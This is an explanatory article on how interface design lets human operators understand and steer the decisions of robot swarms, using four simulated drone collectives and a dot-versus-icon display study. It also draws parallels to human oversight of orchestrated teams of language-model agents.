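# Designing controls and explanations that let human operators estimate and influence an AI system's decisions

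## What an operator has to estimate and influence

Human-collective interaction is a branch of human-robot interaction in which a person, the operator, supervises a large group of machines through an interface and can intervene in what they do. The group is a collective, meaning that its members are automated and their interactions produce a joint decision, with or without a central coordinator. In robotics, the word usually implies a large group. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody et al., 2020) reserves it for groups of at least fifty simple robots.

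In one set of experiments, a single operator watches four collectives, each of 200 simulated drones, over about two square kilometres of city. Each collective must choose the most valuable target within 500 metres of its hub (a best-of-n decision, where n is the number of options), move the hub there, and repeat the process from the new position. Drones fly out, assess targets, and return to the hub to recruit other drones, much as scout bees do when a colony needs a new nest. Once enough drones back one target, the whole collective moves. No single drone makes the decision, so the operator cannot explain it by examining one drone or change it by overruling one.

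Behaviour of this kind is emergent. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) explains that it comes from the local rules each robot follows in response to its neighbours and surroundings, and that no single robot has a picture of the whole. In a well-known model of animal groups, each animal moves away from neighbours that are too close, lines up with those at a middle distance and approaches those further off. The same rules produce a loose swarm, a rotating ring or one of two kinds of parallel travel, depending on the radii of these three zones and the starting positions, according to *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015). An operator who knew the rules would still have to work out which pattern was coming. No line of the program specifies a ring, so the operator could not edit that pattern directly.

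Kolling and colleagues give three reasons why such a system needs an operator even though its designers built it to run alone. The operator may notice and correct weaknesses in the automation, may have information that never reaches the robots, and may need to tell the robots when the mission's goals change. These reasons hold only if the operator's intervention improves matters, which depends heavily on the interface.

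### Three requirements for the interface

Roundtree and colleagues say that such an interface must let the operator estimate the collective's decision-making process, identify controls suitable for influencing it, and implement the controls chosen. They credit this list to Cody's doctoral thesis, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (2018), which developed both a decision algorithm for robot collectives and the means for a person to share in the decision. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020), a later account of the same interface, lists visibility of the collective's state, communication with the hub only, and autonomy that the operator can raise or lower. The first item is the same in both lists. The other two items in the later list describe this particular operator's working conditions, in which a radio link reaches the drones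 only at the hub and the drones can also finish the job unaided. The thesis's list is more general and applies to systems without hubs or drones.

The requirements are separate because an operator can meet one and fail the next. Suppose a collective is settling on a mediocre target. The operator may not notice. An operator who does notice may not know whether it is better to weaken support for that target or build support for a better one. An operator who knows what to do may still pick the wrong collective from the menu. This is a real possibility in the interface Cody and colleagues describe, where each request requires choosing a command, a collective and a target, then pressing a button.

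They also depend on one another in a fixed order. A lever, meaning anything the operator can change that alters the likely decision, may exist only in certain states. The interface in these experiments has a command that makes a collective stop deliberating and go to a target the operator chooses, but it rejects the command unless at least 30% of the collective already supports that target. An operator who misjudges the level of support will therefore also misjudge which levers are available.

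Operators choose a control by interpreting the display through a mental model, their internal picture of how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do and how it will respond. Mental models go wrong in ordinary ways. Roundtree and colleagues found operators repeating an order to abandon a target because the display still showed some drones supporting it. The order had worked, but the operators expected support to drop to zero at once.

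The quality an interface needs here is usually called transparency, the degree to which the interface lets the operator understand what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Definitions vary, however. Roundtree and colleagues collect earlier ones that treat transparency as, among other things, a process, a mechanism, a property of the interface and an explanation. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, also count "directable", the operator's ability to guide the problem-solving, among the factors that directly affect transparency. This makes some sense, because an operator who cannot act on information gains little from it. But the word then covers all three requirements, so a finding that one design is "more transparent" than another does not show whether people understood the collective better or merely found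 it easier to command. In the narrower sense given first, transparency covers the first requirement and part of the second.

### Knowing the state and predicting an effect

Research on operators takes its account of understanding from aviation and other fields where people supervise fast-moving systems. Its central concept is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. Cody and colleagues turned these levels into questions for operators to answer while they worked. "Which collective is investigating Target 1?" tests perception. "Which target is the best choice for Collective III?" tests comprehension, because the operator must relate the values and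 positions of several targets to the collective's decision. "Which collective will make the next decision?" tests projection.

The last question is about what will happen if the operator does not intervene. An operator could answer it correctly every time and still not know what any command would do. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) write that supervising a swarm requires both understanding its state and predicting how human inputs will affect its behaviour, which they call "related but distinct capabilities".

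The notation of control theory makes the difference exact. Let x(t) be the full state of the collective at time t, which here would include the position of every drone and the target it favours. Let u(t) be the operator's input, with u = 0 for no input. The collective then changes according to some rule

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

usually with an element of chance in f. The operator never sees x(t), only a display y(t) = h(x(t)) that leaves most of it out. Estimating the state means working back from y to x. Projection in Endsley's sense means running f forward with u = 0. Predicting the effect of a command means running f forward twice from the same state, once with the command and once without it, and comparing the results. To identify a suitable control, the operator has to repeat the comparison for each command on offer and for each moment at which it could go out. Nobody does this arithmetic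 in their head, of course. The operator's mental model is a rough substitute for f, and it can be good enough for projection while being quite wrong about u, particularly if the operator has spent more time watching than intervening.

A better display therefore helps with the second ability only up to a point. Kolling and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to isolating this ability. Operators were given a simulated swarm of robots scattered at random among obstacles, and chose between a command to disperse the robots and one to gather them, aiming to cover as much of the area as possible. Over fifty trials, the average share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%. Guessing would have produced 50%, so people began with only a slight sense of what the two commands would do and developed a fair one through practice. The result is encouraging but modest, because there were only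 two commands and operators still chose wrongly one time in five after fifty attempts.

Timing makes the prediction harder. According to the abstract that Carnegie Mellon University published for Nagavalli's doctoral defence, how a swarm develops depends on both the timing and the sequence of the operator's inputs, so the same command can have different results a minute apart. In some cases the swarm reaches a new goal sooner if the operator waits before giving the order, which is called neglect benevolence. An operator who did not already know how the swarm responds could not work this out from its present state.

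### How effort grows with the size of the group

An interface may meet all three requirements for five robots and fail for two hundred because the operator runs out of attention. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis describe how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n, just as computer scientists describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input.

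If the robots work independently and each needs the same attention, the operator's effort is proportional to the number of robots, or O(n). This is the case when robots search separate parts of a collapsed building, or when a person must approve each release of a weapon. The workload is at least predictable, and twice as many operators can handle twice as many robots. Olsen and Wood call the number of robots that one user can run the fan-out, and relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction with it takes. If each robot needs one minute of attention for ten minutes of useful work, one person could run about ten.

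Within O(n) control, the interface can still save effort by directing the operator to the robot that most needs help. Sycara and Lewis tested this in simulated urban search and rescue, with robots that reported their own faults. Operators saw either the whole list of requests or one request at a time, ordered by arrival or by shortest repair. The whole list and the shortest-repair order both led to fewer false reports of victims than order of arrival did. Operators in those two groups also seemed to mark victims and recover robots faster, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. However, operators who saw the whole list missed more victims than operators in either of the other groups.

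At the other extreme, the operator's effort is O(1), meaning it stays constant however many robots there are. An operator who draws a region on a map and orders a search of it performs one action, whether ten robots respond or a thousand. This works only if the robots coordinate everything among themselves, from avoiding collisions to dividing up the ground. Swarms are attractive because they let the operator treat the whole group as one unit. But Sycara and Lewis point out that the behaviour of such a system is "baked in" when its designers build it, which makes it hard to influence once it is running.

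The worst case is a task in which the robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate by themselves. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator must have the other push to straighten it, and then return to the first. The operator's effort then grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n). For example, if any pair of robots might need adjusting to each other, four robots make 6 pairs and two hundred make 19,900. Sycara and Lewis call the exact shape of these effort curves a hypothesis. But earlier experiments had led them to expect that O(>n) control would be extremely difficult even for small teams, and they concentrated on the other two kinds.

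Real tasks mix the categories. In the four-collective experiments, the operator addresses a whole collective at a time, which looks like O(1), but the command to investigate a target converts only ten uncommitted drones into supporters. That is 5% of a collective of 200 but would be 0.5% of a collective of 2,000, so an operator who wanted to shift the same share directly would have to repeat the command ten times as often, unless the designers scaled it up. The operator also has to divide attention among four collectives. These depend on each other, as the robots do in the box-pushing problem, though to a lesser degree, because their search areas overlap and the operator has to keep two of them from moving to the same target.

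### Teams of language-model agents

The same questions arise in software. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and exchanging messages. Developers run such agents in teams, often under an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task into subtasks and assigns them to others. The final answer or action depends on what the agents passed to one another, and no single agent's output may be enough to explain it. If one agent misreads a document and three others build on its summary, the person in charge has to discover this, work out which correction would still change the result, and get it to the right place.

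The parallel with drone swarms is far from complete. Kolling and colleagues distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems, which have explicit goals, individual and group plans, and members with different roles. A team of agents under an orchestrator resembles these other systems more closely. Its goals and plans exist as text that a person can read, and the operator can often write to one particular agent, whereas Walker notes that the robots in a swarm typically cannot receive orders individually. The operator therefore has more to inspect and more ways to intervene, but some of these take more effort as the team grows. Sending a single instruction to the orchestrator takes the same effort for thirty agents as for three, while reading every agent's record of its work takes ten times as much. Correcting one agent by hand resembles the box-pushing case, because the operator must then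 find every other agent that has already relied on the mistake.

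## How a collective reaches a decision

At any moment, each drone in the four-collective experiments is in one of four states. An uncommitted drone explores for targets or waits in the hub, where other drones can recruit it. A favouring drone backs one target, occasionally flies back to reassess it, and tries to recruit others between trips. A committed drone has stopped deliberating, and an executing drone is flying to the chosen target. As Roundtree and colleagues explain, drones exchange information only inside the hub, so a drone that is out exploring or assessing cannot persuade others or hear from them.

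### How targets gain and lose support

The rules of deliberation come from honeybees. Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, turned studies of how swarms choose a nest site into rules for individual robots, and Cody and colleagues adopted these rules in their original model. Four processes change how many drones favour a target:

- Discovery: an uncommitted drone finds the target by itself.
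- Abandonment: a supporter gives the target up.
- Recruitment: a supporter wins over an uncommitted drone.
- Inhibition: a supporter of a rival target makes a drone drop its support and become uncommitted again.

An inhibited drone becomes available to all sides rather than joining the rival straight away. This helps the collective avoid a deadlock between equally good targets.

Let Sᵢ be the share of the collective that favours target i, and U the uncommitted share. Reina and colleagues describe the average behaviour of a large collective with one equation per target:

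dSᵢ/dt = γᵢU − αᵢSᵢ + ρᵢSᵢU − Sᵢ Σⱼ σⱼSⱼ

The terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment and inhibition, in that order, and the sum covers every rival target j. The recruitment and inhibition terms each multiply two shares because both processes require two drones to meet. An early lead therefore tends to grow, because a target with more supporters gains more recruits and inhibits more rivals.

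The value of each target enters through the rates. In the original model, N is the number of drones in the collective, Nᵢ the number that favour target i, and vᵢ the target's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities are then:

- discovery of target i: vᵢ g(dᵢ), where g falls as the distance dᵢ from the hub grows
- abandonment of target i: α/vᵢ, where α is a constant
- recruitment to target i: vᵢNᵢ/N
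- inhibition of a drone that favours target i: the sum of vⱼNⱼ/N over all rival targets j

Supporters of good targets therefore stay longer and recruit more effectively. But target values in these experiments range only from 0.7 to 1.0, so a supporter of the best target is at most 1.43 times as persuasive as a supporter of the worst. A target with twice as many supporters as its rival therefore gains new ones faster, whatever the values of the two targets.

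### How drones detect a quorum

Each drone stores the last fifteen messages it received in the hub, since it cannot count a target's supporters across the whole collective. If all fifteen came from drones in its own state that back the same target, it treats this as a quorum, meaning enough support to stop deliberating. It clears the stored messages whenever it changes state.

Roundtree and colleagues describe the same process at the level of the whole group. A collective commits to a target when 30% of its members (60 drones) favour it and moves when 50% (100 drones) do. The fifteen messages give only an estimate of such a share, and they come only from drones that are in the hub at the time. Reina and colleagues set the rates of leaving and returning so that about a tenth of the group is there at a time, and Cody and colleagues use the same nine-to-one ratio for uncommitted drones. The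 test is also very sensitive to disagreement. If each message independently had a 90% chance of matching, all fifteen would match about one time in five, but with a 70% chance they would do so only about one time in two hundred.

A committed drone stays in the hub and commits any deliberating drone it meets. Once the committed drones detect a quorum among themselves, they prepare to move. They leave after a further quorum or a long enough silence. When they arrive, another quorum returns them to the uncommitted state, and the next decision begins. Because commitment spreads by contact, support that has shifted gradually for minutes can suddenly become lopsided. An operator who extrapolates from the slow phase will probably overestimate the time left.

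### The experimental task

The four hubs start each trial 600 metres apart at the corners of a square. Cody and colleagues place four targets around each hub, sixteen in all, at distances of 150, 250 or 350 metres. Each drone's estimate of a target's value has a 10% error, so a single drone can easily confuse a target worth 0.9 with one worth 1.0. The operator sees a target only after a drone has found it and returned to the hub, and the displayed value fluctuates at first as estimates come in.

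In an easy decision, the best target is the closest, at 150 metres, and in a difficult one it is the furthest, at 350 metres. This arrangement controls only a collective's first decision. After the hub has moved, the difficulty of the next decision depends on which targets remain nearby. Each trial has two sections of at least six decisions each, one starting with easy decisions and the other with difficult ones. If two collectives head for the same target, the first to arrive takes it and the other goes back to where it was.

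The simulation makes optimistic assumptions about the drones. They fly at a constant 60 km/h for at least an hour, whereas Cody and colleagues note that many commercial drones with comparable speeds can fly for only about 25 minutes. The simulated drones also pass messages over 30 metres reliably enough for the hub to work as a meeting place.

The experiments compare the original decision model with two others. A bias-reducing model corrects for distance. In a baseline model, drones find and assess targets but cannot recruit or inhibit one another, so the operator has to build support for a target by issuing commands.

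### Why nearby targets win

In his thesis, Cody describes how features of the environment push collectives towards options that are easy to find, evaluate and reach. This environmental bias helps when the best target is close but hurts when it is far away.

Part of the bias comes from how quickly robots discover each target. Reina and colleagues model the discovery rate as vμe^(−ξd)/d, where d is the distance and μ and ξ are constants fitted to simulated searches. With their constants, robots find a target 1.5 metres away about 3.8 times as fast as an equally good one 3.5 metres away. Their arena is small, but these distances are in the same proportion as 150 and 350 metres. Cody and colleagues fitted new constants to fifty simulations of their own drones.

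The rest comes from travel time. At 60 km/h, a round trip to a target 350 metres away takes 42 seconds, against 18 seconds for one at 150 metres, so supporters of the nearer target can return to the hub and recruit more than twice as often. Reina and colleagues found that travel time hardly mattered in their simulations, because their robots became available to interact at a rate that did not depend on the target's distance. Their 500 simulated robots chose a target worth 1.0 at 2.5 metres over one worth 0.7 at 1.5 metres. Cody and colleagues tie a drone's return to the length of its trip, which is more realistic and puts distant targets at a greater disadvantage.

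The bias-reducing model counters the handicap in two ways. The first, interaction delay, makes supporters of nearby targets wait in the hub before they recruit, while supporters of rival targets can still inhibit them. After a reassessment trip, the average wait is (τmax − τᵢ)/vᵢ, where τᵢ is the round-trip time to the target, τmax is the round-trip time to the edge of the search area, and vᵢ is the target's value. If the edge is 500 metres away, τmax is 60 seconds. A supporter of a target worth 1.0 at 350 metres then travels for 42 seconds and waits for 18, a total of 60 seconds. A supporter of a target worth 0.8 at 150 metres travels for 18 seconds and waits for about 52, a total of about 70 seconds. The nearer target no longer has an advantage, and its supporters take about ten seconds longer per trip because its value is lower.

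The other correction, interaction frequency, makes supporters of distant targets recruit and inhibit more often. It multiplies their weight by the target's distance divided by the minimum target distance. Suppose target A has a value of 1.0, lies 350 metres from the hub and has 20 supporters, while target B has a value of 0.8, lies 150 metres away and has 40. In the original model, the recruitment probabilities are

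A: 1.0 × 20/200 = 0.10
B: 0.8 × 40/200 = 0.16

so the worse target recruits faster and its lead grows. With 150 metres as the minimum distance, the bias-reducing model multiplies A's figure by 350/150 and leaves B's unchanged:

A: 0.10 × 2.33 = 0.23
B: 0.16 × 1 = 0.16

Now A recruits faster, even though it has half as many supporters. The inhibition probabilities change in the same way. If these are the only two targets, a supporter of B faces a 0.23 chance of inhibition instead of 0.10, while a supporter of A still faces 0.16.

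The multiplier depends on distance alone, so it favours distant targets even when they are poor. With equal support, a target worth 0.7 at 350 metres would recruit 1.6 times as fast as one worth 1.0 at 150 metres. The correction relies on distant targets starting with fewer supporters. An operator who knows only the value and support of each target could predict the wrong winner.

### Results without an operator

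Cody and colleagues ran the original and bias-reducing models ten times on each of 28 trials, with nobody intervening. The averages were:

| | Original model | Bias-reducing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Correct, difficult decisions | 6.8% | 64.0% |
| Time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 4.79 min |
| Time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 4.17 min |
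| Time, difficult decisions | 3.20 min | 5.77 min |

On difficult decisions, the original model chose the best target far less often than the 25% expected from random choice among four targets. Collectives often rushed to a poor target nearby even after discovering the best one, so failure to find the best target does not fully explain these errors. When a collective had discovered both targets, an operator would have both on the map and could see that the collective was favoring the wrong one.

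The bias-reducing model was 57 percentage points more accurate than the original on difficult decisions, a more than ninefold increase. (Cody and colleagues write "57% more accurate", which understates the gain.) In these trials it was also slightly more accurate on easy decisions, where its bonus for distant targets might have been expected to cause errors. But it got more than a third of the difficult decisions wrong and took about twice as long overall. Where a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, the original model might be preferable for targets known to be close.

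Operators can infer little about accuracy from decision time unless they also know where the best target is. With the original model, slower decisions were more often correct when the decision was difficult (r = 0.44) and less often correct when it was easy (r = −0.37). A long deliberation may mean that a distant target is gaining support, or that support is shifting away from a good target nearby.

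Newer work suggests that swarms using inhibition are generally at risk of settling clearly on the worse option. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2026) compared inhibition with a simpler rule in which each robot copies a random neighbour's opinion. They varied how often robots took opinions from outside the group's deliberation, such as from their own discoveries or tampered messages, and whether this information favoured the better or the worse option. The copying rule often left the swarm split. Inhibition produced a clear majority faster and under a wide range of conditions, but sometimes for the worse option. Larger swarms made this mistake less often. The same broad patterns appeared in 24 experiments with fifty physical robots.

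The operator may therefore need to interpret the same display differently depending on which rule the collective follows. Under the copying rule, a narrow majority may disappear on its own, and a split may be the normal state. Under inhibition, the operator should expect the collective to agree on something, but that agreement is not strong evidence that it has chosen well.

### Where the decision lies in a team of language-model agents

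Teams of language-model agents have no common decision rule like the drones'. *InconLens* (2026) distinguishes hierarchical, centralised and decentralised teams, and teams that share a pool of messages. Centralised teams, which have an orchestrator, are among the most widely used. Their decisions are spread across the orchestrator's plan, the graph of subtasks, the agents' messages, the files they share, and the computation inside each model.

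In *E³-Orch* (2026), the orchestrator responds to a request by proposing an intermediate goal and dividing it into subtasks, noting which ones need the results of others. It assigns each subtask to an agent based on the agent's abilities, cost and tools. Subtasks start as soon as their inputs are ready, so independent ones run in parallel. The orchestrator then combines the results and either begins another round or gives a final answer.

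Much of the decision can therefore be settled before any other agent starts work. Suppose a company asks a team of agents to recommend a supplier, and the orchestrator creates subtasks to research only three of the four candidates. The fourth cannot be recommended, however well the agents research the others. It is like a target that no drone has discovered, except that here a person could spot the omission by reading the plan.

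A system's architecture determines how much of its decision route a person can examine in advance. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a router-worker system, in which a router matches each request to one of several predefined tasks and calls the agent responsible. A person can examine all the possible routes beforehand. In an orchestrator-worker system, a model determines how many model calls the task will take, so the route doesn't exist until the work is under way.

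A graph makes the plan easier to inspect than a list does, because it shows which results feed into which subtasks. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each node is a subtask and each arrow shows data passing from one subtask to another. Each node displays its agent, inputs, outputs and status, and a log of what the agent did. A search agent's log includes its queries, the results and its summary of them. A person who doubts the final answer can follow the arrows back to the subtask where the problem began. According to the paper, most existing systems show only the final answer or, at best, a linear plan, so whether an operator can inspect the graph depends more on how the product is designed than on what is technically possible.

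The plan may also change during the work. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) includes the instructions for an orchestrator that can add, alter or cancel tasks when new files appear. An operator who approved the original plan may no longer know what the team is doing.

An operator can read the agents' messages if the system keeps them. The number of places to look depends on which agents can message each other. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which agents communicate only with the orchestrator, so all messages pass through one point. *Orchestral AI* (2026) proposes that agents call one another as they call any other tool, which leaves the calls visible in the program's code and saved conversations. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature, off by default, in which several sessions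 of its coding assistant work from shared tasks and message one another. An operator who reads only the orchestrator's messages in such a team could miss an exchange that changed the result.

The orchestrator's messages are still the natural place to start for a quick overview. *InconLens* treats them as a compact summary of the team's progress and changes of strategy. But a language model writes them, and they will leave out any agent's mistake that the orchestrator didn't detect.

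Anyone with access can also inspect files and shared memory. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, all the agents write to a shared memory, but only the orchestrator reads it, using it to reconstruct the state of the task at every step. One wrong entry can therefore affect everything the orchestrator does next. The instructions in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* increase this risk by telling the orchestrator to treat intermediate files as "Ground Truth" to prevent overthinking. Drones keep reassessing their targets and can abandon them, but an orchestrator that follows this instruction has little reason to return to a finished file.

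A trace, the record an agent system shows its user, can bring much of this together. The system in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) records the time, type, agent role and content of every event. An operator can use this record to establish that an agent read a faulty file before it wrote its recommendation, but not that the file caused the recommendation, because the model produced the recommendation through internal numerical computation that nobody can read directly. Researchers with access to a model's internals can interpret some of it, but most operators see only the model's input and output text.

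An operator can read much more of an agent team's state than of the drones' state. But the drones' designers can write down the rule that turns one state into the next, while no one can write down the rule by which each model in an agent team responds to the team's state.

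## Displaying the state of the collective

Interface designers have traditionally drawn every member of a collective at its location, which means 800 moving dots in the four-collective experiments. An interface can instead show a summary, such as the share of a collective that supports each target or the outline of the area a swarm occupies.

### What each kind of display hides

A display of every member provides a lot of information, but the operator has to summarize it. Someone watching 200 dots can see roughly where they are flying, but would struggle to tell whether 50 or 70 support a target. The difference matters in these experiments because a collective commits to a target once 60 members support it.

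People recognise patterns in moving groups quite well. In *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) showed people three swarm behaviours against background noise. Participants were good at recognising all three, though robots gathering at one point were easier to recognise than robots flocking or dispersing. People judge a group's position less reliably. According to *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, people's estimates of a motionless group's centre shift in the direction the group seems to be heading.

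A summary saves the operator from having to combine data from individual robots, but it makes different states look alike. Suppose the display shows only the centre of a swarm and an ellipse around it. Five numbers (two for the centre, two for the ellipse's length and width, one for its angle) then replace the position and heading of every robot. A ring of robots and a solid cluster can produce the same ellipse. If the swarm splits into two equal groups, the centre falls between them, where there may be no robots. A designer who foresees such a problem can sometimes fix it with little extra data. Kolling and colleagues report that small samples of robots' turning speeds and of how close their neighbours are can be enough to tell a travelling swarm from a circling one.

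The detail lost in a summary matters only if states that look the same would develop differently or call for different commands. Control theorists study a related property called observability, which is whether a system's full state can be worked out from its outputs over time. In the four-collective task, a summary need not lose much, because the equation for the original decision model includes the share of drones that favour each target but not the position of any drone. An operator who knows these shares and each target's value and distance has most of what is needed to predict the decision.

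Other tasks depend on individual robots. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a tablet interface for guiding 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards. It draws every robot, with active ones in dark blue, deactivated ones in light blue and trapped ones in yellow. The operator frees a trapped robot by swiping near it, so a count of trapped robots would be little use without their positions. In a study with 31 participants, more than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, and more than half stayed active in nearly 94%. The study tested only this interface, so it shows that drawing every robot can work for a swarm of 20, but not that it works better than a summary. The designers decided against letting operators tap a single robot, even in a swarm this small, because robots close together are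 too hard to pick out. Instead, a swipe pushes every robot within a set radius.

### Dots and icons

Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays for the four-collective task. They call them the Individual Agents and Collective interfaces, but "dot display" and "icon display" are easier to keep apart. Both have a central map, an area for issuing commands, and an area that logs commands and explains why the system has rejected one. On both maps, Roman numerals identify the collectives and ordinary numbers identify the targets. The main differences are:

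| Element | Dot display | Icon display |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | A moving dot for each: yellow if uncommitted, green if favouring a target, blue if committed or executing | None |
| State of a collective | Colours of its dots | Four quadrants for the four states, each a brighter white the more drones are in that state |
| Value of a target | Whole icon green, brighter and more opaque for higher values | Top half green, on the same principle |
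| Support for a target | Streams of dots between hub and target | Bottom half blue, more opaque for more support |
| Support above 30% | Dots turn blue as drones commit | Blue outline around the target |
| Move to a target | Dots and hub travel to the target | Target and collective outlined in green; the collective's outline travels to the target |

The blue half of a target's icon shows the support of whichever collective backs it most, but does not identify that collective, so the operator has to look further if more than one collective can reach the target. Opacity is also an imprecise way to show a target's value, since two targets with similar values will have almost the same shade of green.

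In both displays, right-clicking a collective opens a window with the exact number of drones in each state, and right-clicking a target opens one with the exact percentage of each collective that supports it. Left-clicking a collective outlines the targets within its range, with different colours for targets it is investigating and targets the operator has told it to abandon. Since both displays provide the numbers on request, the comparison is between what they show by default.

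The dot display also depends on tracking 800 drones all over the map, even though the operator's commands reach them only at the hub. A real system with such a limited radio link could probably not keep all those positions up to date. It could more easily collect the information for the icons, because drones report to the hub anyway.

### Results of the comparison

The comparison covers 56 people, 28 for each display, and each person's first twelve decisions with the bias-reducing model. The operator and collective together chose the best target in 75.0% of decisions with the dots and 88.4% with the icons. The figures were 81.4% and 94.4% for easy decisions, and 66.2% and 81.4% for difficult ones. Decisions took slightly less time with the icons, averaging 3.97 minutes compared with 4.32 for the dots. All these differences were statistically significant.

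Without an operator, the same model chose correctly about 74% of the time in simulations run for each experiment. Operators added about one percentage point of accuracy with the dot display and about fourteen with the icon display. Roundtree and colleagues report even the smaller gain as highly significant, but their test seems to have compared single decisions, each scored 0 or 100, with simulation scores averaged over several runs. These have very different distributions, so the test does not show that operators with the dot display improved accuracy much. Those operators did save about half a minute per decision.

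The average value of the chosen targets was 90.3 out of 100 with the dots and 92.1 with the icons, which was not a significant difference. Operators who missed the best target often chose one that was nearly as good. The accuracy figures therefore overstate how much the mistakes mattered here, though they would not in a task where only the best option is acceptable.

While they worked, operators answered twelve questions that tested their situation awareness:

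| Questions answered correctly | Dot display | Icon display |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% |

The largest gap is in perception, the level at which one might have expected a display of every member to do well. One possible reason is that the questions asked for things that are hard to read from dots. The answers to sixteen of the 24 questions depended on figures in the pop-up windows, and operators with the icon display kept more of these windows open. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators with the dots may have mixed up the Roman and ordinary numerals. That explanation is less likely and cannot be complete, because both displays use the same numerals.

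Operators also rated their understanding of the collectives significantly higher with the icons (5.82 on a seven-point scale) than with the dots (4.89). Spatial ability seemed to matter less with the icons. With the dots, people who did better on a test of mentally rotating objects answered slightly more questions correctly (r = 0.17), but Roundtree and colleagues found no such correlation with the icons. They consider this an advantage of the icon display, because a good interface should not require unusual abilities.

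### Evidence in favour of the dots

The icon display was slightly more cluttered in use than the dot display, although it was supposed to be less so. Roundtree and colleagues measured clutter as the total area of everything on the screen divided by the screen's area. While operators were answering questions, clutter was 30.1% with the dots and 31.4% with the icons. Fixed panels account for about 24 percentage points of each figure. All 800 dots cover only about 2.5% of the screen, whereas a single target window covers 1.6%, as much as 514 dots. By this measure, the icon operators had the equivalent of two or three extra windows open.

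This did no obvious harm, since they also answered more questions correctly, but it suggests that the icons alone were not enough. Operators with the dots may have needed fewer windows because they could watch streams of drones forming between a hub and a target. Roundtree and colleagues propose adding some of this information to the icons, for example by labelling a collective "F8" when it favours Target 8. The icon display was also more mentally demanding, scoring 23.6 against 19.3 on the mental part of a standard workload questionnaire, although its overall workload score was lower.

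More worryingly, when operators used the command to abandon a target, that target was the best one 43.6% of the time with the icons and 32.4% with the dots. The difference was not significant, and operators used the command only about once in ten decisions, so each percentage is based on roughly thirty commands. Some of these commands may have been sensible, because operators had to stop two collectives from moving to the same target. Still, only half of each target's icon shows its value, and Roundtree and colleagues suspect that this made the best targets harder to spot.

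### What separate experiments can show

The operators took part in separate experiments, those with the dots at Oregon State University and those with the icons at Vanderbilt University. They were not randomly assigned to a display, so any difference between the groups, the equipment or the procedure could have contributed to the results.

Some of these differences probably did not affect the comparison. The groups used computers for similar amounts of time each week and had similar scores on the mental rotation test. The icon group reported less skill at video games, which is unlikely to explain why it did better. The simulations without an operator were about equally accurate in both experiments, so neither group seems to have had an easier task.

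The order of the trials is a more serious problem. Roundtree and colleagues report in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* that everyone at Oregon State used the bias-reducing model first, while operators at Vanderbilt used the original and bias-reducing models in random order. Roughly half of the icon group had therefore already completed a trial of about twenty minutes with the original model, using the same commands and display, before the trial used in the comparison. This practice might account for part of the 13-point difference in accuracy, and the published averages combine operators with and without it.

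The displays also differ in several ways, so even a randomised experiment comparing them would not show whether operators benefited from the missing dots, the outline at 30% support or the blue half of the target icons. The evidence makes it unlikely that hiding the drones did serious harm in this task. It is weaker evidence that hiding them caused the improvement, and it gives no reliable estimate of the size of the improvement elsewhere.

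### Other tests of summaries

Studies of moving swarms avoid some of these problems. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, showed people swarms performing one of three behaviours and asked them to predict each swarm's future state. They compared four displays:

- the position and heading of every robot
- the average position of the swarm and an ellipse around it
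- a few robots at the edge of the swarm
- a few robots spread evenly through it

People predicted as accurately from the centre and ellipse as from the full display, but less accurately from both displays that showed only a few robots. A plausible reason is that the centre and ellipse combine information from every robot, whereas a sample leaves most of it out. The results support this kind of summary, but they do not mean that people can predict equally well from any small amount of information.

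An earlier study, *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012), reached a similar conclusion about control. Operators guided a foraging swarm over links with three levels of bandwidth. As Kolling and colleagues describe the conditions, the lowest level let one robot report its position at each time step. At the middle level, the robots jointly calculated the swarm's centre and average direction and sent only those. At the highest, every robot reported its position. Operators performed poorly at the lowest level, and any difference in their performance between the other two was too small for the study to detect. The summary sent at the middle level also has the practical advantage of staying the same size as the swarm grows.

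Abstract displays have also done worse than displays of every robot, as in an earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues cite. Operators sent a swarm to some places and kept it away from others, and the result was the same with or without obstacles. This makes sense if the operator needs to know whether the edge of the swarm will touch something, because the swarm's centre and outline may be accurate on average and still be wrong about the one robot heading for a wall.

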